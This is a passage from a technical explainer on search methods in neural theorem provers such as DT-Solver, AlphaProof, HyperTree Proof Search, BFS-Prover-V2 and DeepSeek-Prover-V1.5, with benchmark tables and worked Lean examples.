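| DT-Solver | 26.7% | 177 s | 27.6% | 229 s |
| **Mathlib, strongest policy** | | | | |
| Best-first | 39.9% | 61 s | 45.9% | 149 s |
| MCTS without re-expansion | 40.9% | 75 s | 47.1% | 151 s |
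| DT-Solver | 48.4% | 168 s | 48.2% | 175 s |

On PISA with eight samples, DT-Solver gained 9.9 points, or about 59 theorems. With 32 samples it gained 0.3 points, which is about two theorems. Large batches had already supplied most of what re-expansion could add. (The rebuilt LISA scores below the 33.2% of the original, so the table is useful for comparing search methods but not for ranking them against other published results.)

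Some of DT-Solver's gain comes from using time that best-first search left unused. With eight samples on PISA, best-first search used an average of 59 of its 300 seconds, and DT-Solver used three times as much. Restarting a failed best-first search with fresh random samples would also use that time, but Wang, Yuan and colleagues did not test this. Their results show that a prover with re-expansion does not need a well-chosen batch size. DT-Solver with eight samples nearly matched best-first search with 32 on PISA, in 23% less time, and on Mathlib its score was practically the same with either batch size.

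Monte Carlo tree search without virtual nodes, and so without re-expansion, did worse than best-first search on PISA and about one point better on Mathlib, so balancing old and new branches does not fully explain DT-Solver's results. Its PISA searches ended even sooner than those of best-first search, which suggests that they too ran out of states.

Weaker policies benefited more from DT-Solver. With a policy that had not learned from its own searches, DT-Solver raised the Mathlib score from 22.6% to 37.3% with eight samples, and from 35.1% to 39.3% with 32. This makes sense because a weaker policy gives the right tactic a lower probability and so needs more samples to produce it.

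In one example from the DT-Solver paper, the theorem states that for x between 0 and 1, xʸ ≤ xᶻ exactly when z ≤ y. The proof needs the tactic `rw [← not_lt]`, which replaces a ≤ b with "not b < a", twice in a row, presumably because the statement contains two inequalities. After the first use, the policy's batch of suggested tactics did not include the second. DT-Solver tried other branches nine times and then re-expanded that state, although the tree still held 20 unexpanded states. It then found an eleven-step proof. Best-first search with the same policy built a tree only one or two branches wide and emptied its queue before its time was up.

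Wang, Yuan and colleagues also varied c. Larger values, which favour exploration and returning to old states, gave higher success rates.

### Progressive sampling

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, use a simpler rule in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It has no virtual node. Whenever the search passes through a state s, the program checks whether

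$$M(s) \le C\,N(s)^{\alpha}$$

M(s) is the number of batches the policy has already produced at s, and N(s) is the number of visits to s. In progressive sampling, the policy samples another batch at s if the inequality holds. Otherwise, the search chooses among the existing children. Because the exponent α is below 1, the gaps between batches grow longer.

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in an open prover that runs its tree search inside Lean with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It sets C = 0.05 and α = 0.6, with six tactics per batch. After the first batch, M(s) = 1, so the second comes when 0.05 × N^0.6 reaches 1, at about 148 visits. The third comes at about 468.

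Hubert and colleagues chose a C five times smaller, and Kripner and Straka chose one twice as large for NanoProof. The exponent and the batch size are the same in all three provers, but the thresholds differ greatly:

| Prover | C | Visits before the second batch | Visits before the third batch | Batches at the root in a long search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 0.01 | 2,155 | 6,840 | 4 (16,000 simulations) |
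| REAP | 0.05 | 148 | 468 | 12 (8,192 simulations) |
| NanoProof | 0.1 | 47 | 148 | 5 (512 simulations) |

Every simulation, or round of the search loop, visits the root, so the root gets the most batches. States further down share the visits, and most never get a second batch. AlphaProof's training searches start at 250 simulations per theorem, too few for a second batch anywhere in the tree. A state can get a second batch only after several proof attempts have failed and the program has raised the theorem's simulation budget.

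Progressive sampling uses only visit counts to schedule new batches, whereas the virtual node also uses the children's values and the leftover probability. Values still affect progressive sampling indirectly, because a promising state attracts more visits. But two equally visited states get new batches on the same schedule, even if one has an excellent child and the other has only poor ones.

Taken literally, the rule can also leave a state without children for a long time. In REAP, if all six tactics in the first batch fail, the inequality would not allow another batch for 148 visits. *IneqAgent* (2026), an agent that proves inequalities in Lean, makes an explicit exception for this case. It uses a related rule, progressive widening, which limits the number of children instead of batches. With the default settings, the limit grows as the square root of the number of visits, and only accepted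 states count towards it. If a state has no open child left, the agent tries a new extension there even when the limit would forbid one.

For a well-trained policy, further batches matter mostly on hard theorems. Wang, Ren and colleagues compared three versions of their model on 151 miniF2F problems that all three had solved. In the successful searches of the version trained only on existing proofs, the median number of visits to the root was 922, just enough for a fourth batch. After reinforcement learning, the median was 2, so the search had usually found a proof before it could query the policy a second time. This comparison excludes harder theorems, which some versions failed to prove.

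A critic added little here, as in DT-Solver. When Wang, Ren and colleagues replaced its estimates with zero for every state, the prover solved 193 of the 244 miniF2F test problems instead of 195. On problems both versions solved, proofs were about one step longer without the critic.

When the budget is too small for a second batch of tactics, the first has to be as varied as possible. Kripner and Straka therefore limit how many tactics in a batch can begin with the same token. This raised NanoProof's score on the miniF2F validation set by 2.0 points with 16 simulations per theorem, which is too few for any state to reach the 47 visits needed for a second batch.

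### Recognising states the search has already seen

Re-expansion adds tactics to the tree, and many of them lead to states that are already there. Without a check for duplicates, a search can use up its budget on copies of the same few states. Most provers compare each new state with older ones, but they differ in which older ones they check.

REAP's first check converts each new proof state to text and discards the tactic that produced it if the same text already occurs on the path from the theorem to the current state. NanoProof makes a similar check but ignores differences in variable names, spacing and the order of goals.

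A second check compares the new state with its siblings. In the theorem f k = 0, where k = 0 and f 0 = 0, the tactics `rw [h₂]` and `simp only [h₂]` both produce the goal f 0 = 0. AlphaProof merges such tactics, keeping the one that is shorter and faster to run. REAP also merges them and adds the new tactic's probability weight to the existing branch.

This addition also makes a branch's weight close to a count of the accepted samples that led to it, because REAP flattens the policy's probabilities by dividing each log-probability by 150. A tactic with a probability of 0.3 then has a weight of 0.992, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.955. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes the company Harmonic's Lean prover, uses the share of samples itself as the weight. It explains that a tactic with many equivalent spellings divides its probability among them, so the probability of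 any one spelling understates how much the policy favours that step.

The widest check looks for duplicates across the entire search. HOList already let identical goals share one node, so a proof found in one branch counted in every branch with that goal. Aristotle merges equivalent states wherever they occur, which turns its search tree into a graph where a state can have several parents. Passing results back can take longer in a graph than in a tree, because in the worst case an update visits every state instead of a single path. The Harmonic team saw no slowdown from this in practice.

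Merging states across the whole search can also create loops, since a tactic may lead back to an ancestor of the current state. Because a chain of steps that returns to its starting point proves nothing, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* requires a finished proof to contain no cycles, though the search graph may contain them.

Aristotle's policy also reads the earlier steps of the proof as well as the current state. In principle the state contains everything the next step needs, but the team found that including the history reduced loops, which they call "circular trajectories", and let the policy continue one line of argument instead of branching at every state to cover all possible strategies.

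The other addition deals with false goals. A search can work on one indefinitely because Lean still accepts many tactics on it. For each state with a single goal, Aristotle adds a branch in which the goal is the negation of the original. If the search proves the negation, it abandons the original state. For example, the goal 2 + x = 5 is false for arbitrary x, and the search can prove its negation, that some x makes the equation false, with x = 0.

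Even with these checks, a search can move among nearly identical states. REAP's records include an example in which the model had to prove that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n numbers. A late version of the model, which already had the path check, produced a proof of about seventy lines that repeatedly normalises the same algebraic expressions and starts a second induction inside the first. The final version proved the theorem in about twenty lines. Wang, Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the training signal, which subtracts one unit for every tactic and so favours short proofs. But the final version also combines several operations in one tactic, so a shorter proof does not always mean less work for Lean.

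## What changes when one step leaves several goals to prove?

A search that stores whole proof states can backtrack after a failure, but it treats all open goals as one problem. Many tactics leave several goals. Induction leaves a base case and an induction step, and a case analysis leaves one goal per case. The proof needs all of them, but work on one often doesn't affect the others. Some provers therefore give each goal its own node, so that a failure on one goal doesn't discard work on the rest.

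### AND nodes and OR nodes

Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025), in *LeanTree*, a tool for searching Lean proofs goal by goal, use a theorem about natural numbers as their example. A product n * m is zero exactly when n or m is zero:

```lean
theorem mul_eq_zero_iff (n m : Nat) :
    n * m = 0 ↔ n = 0 ∨ m = 0 := by
  cases n <;> cases m
```

In Lean, a natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number, and `cases n` splits the goal accordingly. The symbol `<;>` runs the next tactic on every goal that the first one leaves. The line therefore leaves four goals:

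```
⊢ 0 * 0 = 0 ↔ 0 = 0 ∨ 0 = 0
⊢ 0 * (m' + 1) = 0 ↔ 0 = 0 ∨ m' + 1 = 0
⊢ (n' + 1) * 0 = 0 ↔ n' + 1 = 0 ∨ 0 = 0
⊢ (n' + 1) * (m' + 1) = 0 ↔ n' + 1 = 0 ∨ m' + 1 = 0
```

An AND-OR tree represents this with two kinds of node. An OR node is a single goal, for which the prover needs only one working tactic. An AND node is the group of goals that a tactic leaves, all of which need proofs. Here the theorem is an OR node, the case analysis leads to an AND node, and the four goals below it are OR nodes.

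### What separate goals save

Suppose each of the four goals closes with probability 0.5 per try. A prover that takes them in order and starts over after any failure needs four successes in a row, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 goal attempts on average. A prover that keeps the proof of every goal it has closed needs two attempts per goal on average, or 8 in total. With ten goals, the averages are 2,046 and 20 attempts.

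The figure of 30 applies to a prover that restarts, such as one that samples whole proofs. A tree of unsplit proof states does better, because it can return to the state in which three goals are closed and only the fourth is open. But most tactics act on the first goal in Lean's list, so the search reaches the fourth goal only after closing the other three. That work is wasted if the fourth goal is unprovable, and if it is merely hard, the search may look for other proofs of the first three, which can't help.

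Separating the goals also lets a prover work on all four at the same time. If it tries every open goal once per round, it finishes in about 3.5 rounds on average. The policy's input is shorter because each node contains one goal instead of four. If the same goal appears in two branches, the prover needs to prove it only once.

The experiment in *LeanTree* tests a related question, whether the policy does better when it sees the current state. Kripner and colleagues gave Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, ten attempts of up to 25 tactics on each miniF2F test problem. It proved 18.4% of the problems when given the state before each tactic, 5.3% without the state, and 9.6% when writing whole proofs. The experiment did not compare split states with unsplit ones, so it gives little evidence of how much splitting itself helps.

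### Goals that share an unresolved variable

Some goals can't be separated. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a prover can cite the transitivity of ≤, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5. The symbol ?m is a metavariable, Lean's term for a hole that a later step has to fill. If one branch closes the first goal by choosing ?m = 7, the second becomes 7 ≤ 5, which is false, so the two goals have to stay in one node until ?m has a value.

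*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small Lean prover that uses a fixed list of elementary tactics, discusses existence claims. To prove that some natural number x satisfies x − 2 = 0, the prover can leave x open, which gives two goals: supply a number ?x, and prove ?x − 2 = 0. Any number closes the first goal, but choosing 5 would make the second false. Working on the second goal first is safer because its proof can determine ?x. For instance, if the second goal were ?x ≥ 2, applying the fact that every number is greater than or equal to itself would set ?x to 2 and close both goals.

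Leaving a variable open is often good mathematics. In a proof about limits, it is easier to work through the estimates first and then read off how small δ has to be. A prover that never left a variable open would have to guess δ at the start. Aniva and colleagues measure the drawback of open variables by counting how many goals depend on one another at a given point, and they prefer tactics that keep the number low.

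Provers differ in how far they split a state into separate goals. LeanTree separates every goal that shares no metavariable with another. REAP, by Wang and colleagues, splits a state only if none of its goals contains an unresolved metavariable. If a state contains the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 and an unrelated third goal, LeanTree would give the third its own node, while REAP would keep all three together until a tactic assigned ?m a value.

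Training data also needs to be converted into trees, since people write Lean proofs as one sequence with the branches nested inside. LeanTree does this conversion and replays each tree in Lean to check it. Its dataset contains 74,706 converted Mathlib proofs, but the conversion failed on 23.0% of Mathlib's tactic proofs. Over a quarter of the failures came from `calc` and `conv`, two constructs that change how a proof is laid out.

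### HyperTree Proof Search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (HTPS), by Meta AI researchers, represents each tactic as an edge from a goal to all the goals it leaves, or to none if it closes the goal. In an ordinary tree, an edge joins only two nodes. A finished proof is a hypertree, a cycle-free structure of these edges that starts at the theorem and leaves no goals open.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search follows a single path down the tree, so at an AND node it would have to pick one goal. A goal that looks easy but is unprovable might then get few visits while the search keeps working on its siblings. HTPS goes into every goal below the chosen tactic, picks a tactic for each, and continues until it reaches goals it has not expanded yet, so it selects a partial proof rather than a single path. The number of goals stays manageable because most tactics leave only one or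 two.

Suppose the selected tactic for the theorem leaves goals A and B. The selected tactic for A leaves A₁ and A₂, and the one for B leaves B₁. The policy proposes tactics for A₁, A₂ and B₁, and the proof assistant checks them. If one of the new tactics closes A₁, its value is 1. If the critic gives A₂ a 0.5 chance of being provable and B₁ a 0.4 chance, the values combine by multiplication:

$$v(\text{theorem}) = \underbrace{(1 \times 0.5)}_{A} \times \underbrace{0.4}_{B} = 0.2$$

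HTPS then adds 0.5 to the total for the tactic used at A, 0.4 for the one at B and 0.2 for the one at the theorem, and uses the averages to guide its next selection. Multiplying assumes that the chances of proving different goals are independent, an assumption the researchers made for simplicity. The product depends only on the goals still open, so a partial proof doesn't lose value for being long, whereas it does under GPT-f's summed log-probability.

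HTPS chooses several partial proofs before it queries the policy, so that it can send the queries in one batch. To avoid repeating choices, it uses virtual loss, a temporary zero reward for tactics already selected in that batch.

The prover, Evariste, also learned while it searched. Instead of alternating rounds of search and training, as in expert iteration, it fetched an updated model every five minutes, and the results of its searches went straight back into training. Several ablations show which parts mattered:

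- On Metamath validation theorems, training the policy on the shortest proof of each theorem gave 68.6%, and training on every proof found gave 57.4%.
- Removing the critic lowered the 68.6% to 64.8%.
- On a set of 160 algebraic identities, the prover reached 78.1% when the critic learned graded values from the search. If the critic instead learned 0 for every goal without a proof, as GPT-f's did, the score was 63.1%, which is worse than the 65.6% with no critic at all.

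The results are now history, but they help separate the search from the training:

| Prover | Metamath test theorems, 32 searches each | miniF2F test set, 64 searches each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, after learning from its own proofs | 56.2% | 36.6% |
| Evariste, before online training | 61.2% | 35.3% |
| Evariste, after online training | 72.4% | 41.0% |

Before online training, Evariste was ahead of GPT-f on Metamath and slightly behind it in Lean, so the new search alone was not enough to beat GPT-f on both. The models also differ in size and pretraining. The paper's best-known figure, 82.6% on Metamath, is the share of validation theorems that Evariste proved at least once during training. It had trained on those statements, though without being given their proofs.

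### AlphaProof's AND nodes

AlphaProof adds AND nodes to its tree search. When a tactic leaves several independent goals, the program makes one copy of the state for each goal and, in each copy, fills the other goals with temporary placeholders. Each copy then behaves like a separate theorem. Once the full proof is assembled, Lean checks it from the beginning, so the final proof can't contain a placeholder.

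The critic estimates how many tactics remain, as a negative number. Hubert and colleagues give an AND node the lowest value among its goals, which corresponds to the longest branch. They note that adding up the branches would be more natural, since the total is the length of the proof, but they chose the minimum because it rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty. For example, splitting a twelve-tactic proof into branches of 6 and 6 scores −6, while 3 and 9 scores −9.

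The rule can also favour a tactic that leaves more work. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals that need 3 and 9 further tactics, and another leaves five goals that need 8 each. The minimum ranks the second tactic higher, −8 against −9, although it requires 40 further tactics instead of 12. HTPS would probably rank the first higher because it multiplies the goals' estimated chances of being provable. If every goal had a 0.8 chance, the product would be 0.64 for two goals and 0.33 for five. The ablations of HTPS and REAP don't vary the rule, so it isn't known which works better.

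When AlphaProof arrives at an AND node, it prefers the goal it expects to be hardest, the reverse of its preference among tactics. If that goal can't be proved, the sooner the search finds out the better. For an OR node, the selection score starts from

$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1}$$

where V is the estimated value and γ = 0.99. For a goal three tactics from the end, Q = 0.99² = 0.98, and for one nine tactics away, Q = 0.99⁸ = 0.92. At an AND node, the search uses 1 − Q instead, which gives 0.02 and 0.08 and puts the harder goal first. It ignores goals that it has already proved.

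PUCT's exploration term weakens this preference. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, the term is 64 times larger at AND nodes than elsewhere. If the estimates for these two goals stayed steady, the harder goal would get about seven of the first ten visits.

REAP also values an AND node by its hardest open goal and visits that goal first. A proved goal counts as zero, so the node's value rises as its hard goals are proved. Wang and colleagues describe no extra multiplier on exploration. Under the same assumptions, REAP would give the harder goal nine of the first ten visits and the easier goal one. This saves effort if the harder goal is the real obstacle, but if the critic has misjudged which goal is hard, REAP takes longer to correct the error.

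### How AlphaProof learned, and what it proved

AlphaProof's policy and critic share one network of 3 billion parameters. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib. The main phase was reinforcement learning on proofs that its own searches had found.

The searches needed far more theorems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Many translations are inaccurate, but even these are useful for training, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as often as to prove them. A scheduling program favoured statements that AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not in others, and increased a statement's search budget after each failure.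 Failed searches added nothing to the training data.

When a long search fails to find a proof, AlphaProof can continue training on the problem itself. A language model writes variants of the target statement, including simpler or more general cases, possible lemmas, and analogous problems. A second program makes small systematic changes to the assumptions and goals. Promising variants become starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then repeats its training loop on the variants and the target, and stops once it proves the target. The idea follows George Pólya's advice to solve a related problem first.

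| Benchmark | Tree search alone | With training on variants |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test set, corrected edition | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| 258 past olympiad problems, without geometry | 43.7% | 58.3% |
| 189 Putnam problems (undergraduate contest) | 39.4% | 56.1% |

The runs in the right-hand column used a thousand times as much computation per problem. The gain varied by subject. Among the olympiad problems, algebra rose from 53.1% to 72.6%, while combinatorics rose only from 13.5% to 20.3%.

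In July, Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's results at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof ("find all functions…"), so the language model Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. It then proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of training on variants of each. Only five contestants had solved Problem 6. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, but took far more time than contestants have.

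### Letting a planner choose the goals

In these searches, the goals come from the tactic the policy proposes. BFS-Prover-V2, a Lean prover from ByteDance, can instead use a second model as a planner to choose goals in advance. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose reasoning model, as the planner in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search…*.

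The planner reads the theorem and writes a list of intermediate claims as Lean `have` statements. The tactic `have` leaves two goals: the claim itself, and the original goal with the claim as an extra assumption. In effect, the planner picks a sequence of AND nodes, and the proof goes through them as follows:

1. Several copies of the prover start best-first searches on the first claim.
2. As soon as one of them finds a proof, a shared record stores it and the others stop.
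3. The claim becomes an assumption for everything that follows, and the provers move to the next claim.
4. If the provers exhaust their budget on a claim, the planner receives the theorem with the claims proved so far and writes a new plan, often with smaller steps where the provers got stuck.

All the provers work together on one claim at a time instead of dividing the claims among themselves. Xin, Zheng and colleagues explain that a hard claim may need the combined effort, and that work on later claims is wasted if an earlier failure leads to a new plan.

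Whether it is faster to concentrate provers on one claim or divide them among several depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. With four provers, four claims and a success probability of 0.5 per attempt, proving all the claims takes 4.3 rounds on average if the provers work together on one claim at a time, and 3.5 if each takes its own claim. At a probability of 0.05, concentrating takes about 22 rounds and dividing about 41, because provers that finish early have nothing to do. Reassigning the idle provers would close most of that gap, so the stronger argument for concentrating is the risk that a new plan will be needed.

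Each search samples only three tactics per expansion, and the length-normalisation factor is 2. If this is the exponent α from the first BFS-Prover, the search strongly favours depth. A path of two steps, each with probability 0.25, then scores −2.77 / 4 = −0.69, well above the −1.39 for the first step alone. Such a search quickly commits to one line of proof, which suits short claims and many parallel attempts.

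The prover learned by expert iteration on about 3 million statements, with roughly ten million searches per round. Training leaves out the tactics to which the policy already assigns high probability. It also leaves out those the policy rates least likely, which on inspection were often needlessly complicated. When progress stalls, the current model proves all earlier problems again, and a new model is trained from scratch on a small selection of the new, cleaner proofs. The new model scores lower at first but later overtakes the old one.

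| BFS-Prover-V2 | miniF2F test set | ProofNet test set |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 82.4% | – |
| 32 billion parameters | 86.1% | 41.4% |
| 32 billion parameters with planner | 95.1% | – |

With the planner, the system solved 22 more of the 244 miniF2F problems. Some of the gain may come from extra searches, because all the miniF2F scores count problems solved in any run and the paper doesn't give equal budgets for the two 32-billion rows. Some may also come from the planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, being better at mathematics than the prover, since a good list of claims can contain most of the idea of a proof.

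BFS-Prover-V2 follows one plan at a time. *LEVER* (2026) presents a search that keeps several decompositions of a goal open and compares them by cost. The choice between decompositions is an OR node, and the lemmas within one decomposition form an AND node. When two decompositions need the same lemma, the system proves it only once and must decide which decomposition's total includes its cost. If both belong to the same goal, each total includes the full cost, since the goal needs the lemma either way. Counting it only toward the first would make the second's total too low. Decompositions of other goals can use the lemma without adding its cost to their totals.

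## How does DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 build a tree out of whole proofs?

In most of the searches described so far, the policy writes one tactic per query. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model for Lean that Xin and colleagues at DeepSeek released in 2024, instead writes a whole proof in every query. The search tree consists of the valid beginnings of many failed proofs.

### Truncate and resume

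Xin and colleagues call the mechanism truncate-and-resume. One expansion works as follows:

1. The program selects a node and looks up the tactics that lead to it, all of which Lean has already accepted.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the theorem, those tactics and, as a comment at the end, the current proof state.
3. The model writes the rest of the proof.
4. Lean checks the old and new text together. If it finds no error, the proof is complete and the search stops.
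5. Otherwise, the program cuts the new text at the first error and discards everything from there on.
6. Each remaining tactic becomes a node, so the valid text forms a chain below the selected node.
7. The program selects a node for the next expansion. This can be any node in the tree, including one in the middle of a chain.

One example in the paper is a contest problem about complex numbers, where the task is to prove that the roots of (2x + 3)(x − 4) + (2x + 3)(x − 6) = 0 add up to 7/2. At the selected node, the goal is to show that the equation holds exactly when x = −3/2 or x = 5. The model factorises the equation and splits the proof into two cases. In the first case, where 2x + 3 = 0, it calls `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, to conclude that x = −3/2. But `linarith` requires an ordering of the numbers, and the complex numbers have none, so Lean reports an error. The program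 keeps the factorisation and the case split and drops the rest.

Xin and colleagues also print a second completion from the same starting point. It uses `linear_combination (1 / 2) * h1` instead of `linarith`, which multiplies 2x + 3 = 0 by one half, and Lean accepts the whole proof. Both completions end with the same lines, which check that −3/2 and 5 are roots and add them. In the failed completion, these correct lines came after the error, so the program discarded them, and the model would have to write them again after resuming.

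*ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this loss in Isabelle. The program replaces only the failing piece of a proof with a placeholder and continues checking. Isabelle's automatic tools then try to fill the gaps. If they can't fill one, the program removes the block around it and has the tools try to prove that block's claim directly. This works best when a proof consists of nested blocks with stated claims, because Isabelle can then check the later blocks without the missing one.

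In GPT-f, an expansion uses 32 short samples to add a single layer of goals below the selected one. In V1.5, a single sample of up to 2,048 tokens can add a long chain of goals. Since the model writes each chain as part of a complete proof, the early tactics usually serve some plan. If the plan is bad, the chain leads further in the wrong direction.

When two completions reach the same state by different tactics, the program keeps one node and stores both versions of the code there. Each time it expands the node, it picks one version at random for the prompt, which may make the model's continuations more varied.

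To teach the model to use state comments, Xin and colleagues added to its training data the state that Lean reported after each tactic of a valid proof. They trained the model to predict these comments as well as the tactics that follow them, which gave it practice in simulating Lean. During a search, the program supplies the true state, so the model needs to simulate Lean only from that point on.

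Xin and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 theorems that it could already prove some of the time. The model wrote 32 proofs for each theorem, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. They tested the model before and after this stage.

### A reward for reaching new states

As in DT-Solver, every node has a virtual node, so the search can return to any state. V1.5 has no critic to help it choose among branches before it finds a proof, so Xin and colleagues reward novelty. An expansion gets a reward of 1 if it adds at least one new node, and 0 otherwise. They call the search RMaxTS, after RMax, an older exploration method that gives the maximum reward for reaching a new state.

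The theorem f k = 0, with the assumptions f 0 = 0 (h₁) and k = 0 (h₂), shows the three possible outcomes of a failed attempt. Suppose the search expands the root three times:

- The first completion starts with `rw [h₁]`, which Lean rejects. Nothing is left after the cut, so the reward is 0.
- The second starts with `rw [h₂]` and then makes an error. The goal f 0 = 0 becomes a new node, and the reward is 1.
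- The third starts with `simp only [h₂]` and then makes an error. It reaches f 0 = 0 again, so the program stores the new code at the existing node, and the reward is 0.

The program adds each reward to the records of every branch on the path from the root to the expanded node and of that node's virtual node. A branch's average reward is high when the model still finds valid steps there that the tree doesn't contain. If the model keeps repeating itself or failing at the first tactic, the average falls and the search moves elsewhere.

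(Anyone who implements RMaxTS from the pseudocode in the published paper should reverse the comparison in the reward line. As printed, it gives 1 to expansions that add nothing, which contradicts the paper's own equation.)

To count as new in the pseudocode, a state only has to differ from its parent's other children. If two tactics lead to the same state in either order, the tree will contain that state twice, and each copy earns a reward. A pair of tactics that swaps a * b to b * a and back also counts as progress, because the program doesn't compare the resulting goal with the identical one two levels up. REAP, NanoProof and Aristotle all have checks that would catch this.

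### Discounting old rewards

New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so a branch's early rewards overstate what it can still offer. A plain average, as in UCB1, gives every past reward the same weight. RMaxTS instead uses discounted UCB, which gives recent rewards more weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{W_\gamma}{N_\gamma} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum N_\gamma}{N_\gamma}}, \qquad W_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,N-t} R_t, \qquad N_\gamma = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,t}$$

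N is the number of visits to the branch, R_t is the reward from visit t, and the sum inside the logarithm covers all branches at the node. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so the most recent reward has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, and a reward from 69 visits ago about one half. The program needs to store only N_γ and W_γ for each branch. At each visit it multiplies both by 0.99, then adds 1 to N_γ and the new reward to W_γ.

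Suppose the search has visited a branch 100 times, and only the first 50 visits earned a reward. The plain average is 0.5. With discounting, W_γ = 23.9 and N_γ = 63.4, so the average is 0.38. After another 50 visits without a reward, the plain average falls to 0.33 and the discounted one to 0.19.

The difference affects the choice when the alternative is a branch that is still productive. Suppose a node has two branches with 100 visits each, and both have earned 50 rewards:

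| Branch | Plain average | UCB1 score | Discounted average | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on the first 50 visits only | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Reward on every second visit | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

UCB1 ranks the two branches equally, while discounted UCB ranks the productive one higher. The discounted exploration bonus is also larger (0.39 against 0.33), because discounting reduces 100 visits to an effective count of 63.

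Discounting has little effect at nodes with few visits. After ten visits, the oldest reward still has a weight of 0.91. Most nodes in a large tree get few visits, so discounting mainly affects choices near the root, which are between whole approaches to the theorem.

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses discounted UCB for a gambler with several slot machines whose payouts change abruptly at unknown times. In this version of UCB, every round reduces the weight of all past rewards, including those from machines the gambler did not play. As an unplayed machine's past rewards lose weight, its exploration bonus grows, and the gambler eventually tries it again. This is sensible if a machine can improve while nobody is playing it.

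In RMaxTS, a branch's record changes only when the search visits that branch. This fits proof search, because a branch runs out of new states only through visits to it, and states found elsewhere don't count against it. It also means the search can abandon a branch for good, because N_γ can't exceed 100 with γ = 0.99 and so the logarithm in the bonus stops growing. If one of two branches adds a new state at every visit and the other never does, the search drops the second after six visits, for as long as the first stays productive. UCB1 would give the second branch about 16 of 6,400 visits. The near-optimality results of Garivier and Moulines apply to their own version of the algorithm and to abrupt changes, so they don't carry over directly to RMaxTS.

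### Results at equal budgets

Xin and colleagues compared RMaxTS with independent sampling, in which the same model writes every proof from the beginning. One completion counts as one sample in both methods. A budget of 16 × 6,400 means 16 separate trees with 6,400 expansions each for RMaxTS, and 102,400 proofs for independent sampling. The figures below are for the model after reinforcement learning, in the mode where it writes explanatory comments before its tactics.

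| Samples per theorem | Runs | Independent sampling | RMaxTS | Extra problems proved by RMaxTS (of 244) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 16 | 54.9% ± 0.7 | 55.0% ± 0.7 | about 0 |
| 4 × 6,400 | 4 | 58.4% ± 0.5 | 59.6% ± 0.6 | about 3 |
| 16 × 6,400 | 1 | 60.2% | 62.7% | 6 |

These are miniF2F test scores from 2024, and the figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. Newer systems have scored higher. For example, Wang and colleagues reached 79.9% in 2026 with REAP, whose model has about a quarter as many parameters. The gap between the two columns matters more than the scores themselves for judging what the tree adds.

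At 3,200 samples, the tree gave no measurable improvement. Liu and colleagues note this and suggest that if a proof goes wrong near the beginning, RMaxTS may use many samples continuing from the bad early steps, whereas an independent attempt starts afresh. In their own Isabelle system, the model therefore rewrites a failed piece only if the rest of the proof is valid. With 500 queries per problem, this rewriting raised their score from 54.5% to 56.1%, or four problems. The two systems use different proof assistants and models, so their gains are not directly comparable.

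Another possible reason is that independent sampling still finds new proofs easily at 3,200 samples. As the budget grows, the model repeats itself more and each extra sample adds less, so a reward for new states would help most at larger budgets. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The six extra problems at 16 × 6,400 were not the hardest ones. Five come from the part of miniF2F based on MATH, a collection of school-competition exercises, and the sixth is a custom algebra problem. Independent sampling had already solved 107 of the 130 MATH-based problems. On the 80 problems from the American contests AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad, both methods solved 24, so this experiment gives no sign that a tree helps most with long olympiad proofs.

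In the runs with 3,200 samples, an independent proof averaged 496 tokens and an RMaxTS completion 245, because the completion starts from existing code. RMaxTS therefore generated about half as many tokens for the same number of samples, so the table understates its advantage per token.

Xin and colleagues' model card on Hugging Face lists 63.5% for RMaxTS and 60.2% for the model alone. The RMaxTS result used twice as many samples and a mixture of two prompts, so the 3.3-point difference does not isolate the effect of the tree.

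ProofNet gave a similar picture. These are the results on its 186 test problems:

| Model | Samples per theorem | Independent sampling | RMaxTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3,200 | 21.0% ± 0.9 | 21.6% ± 0.2 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 4 × 6,400 | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3,200 | 22.0% ± 0.5 | 21.5% ± 0.8 |
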